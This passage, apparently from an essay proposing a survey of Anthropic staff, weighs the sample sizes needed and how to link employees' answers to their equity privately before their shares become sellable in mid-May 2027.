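Recruiting enough participants would also be difficult. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two equal groups, the researchers would need about 390 people in each, or 780 in total. If 15 percent of Anthropic's staff responded, as in the AI Impacts survey, they would have just under 800. Separating the effects of equity, outside wealth and commitment would require more participants.

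Employees would also have to trust the researchers with sensitive information. AIWI lets respondents withhold even the name of their employer, which protects them but prevents researchers from matching their answers to their stock. Anthropic could instead give an outside team each person's approximate equity and vesting dates under a random code, without seeing anyone's answers. Most Anthropic employees should be free to sell by mid-May 2027, so to compare the same people before and after they can sell, researchers would have to collect the first answers before then.
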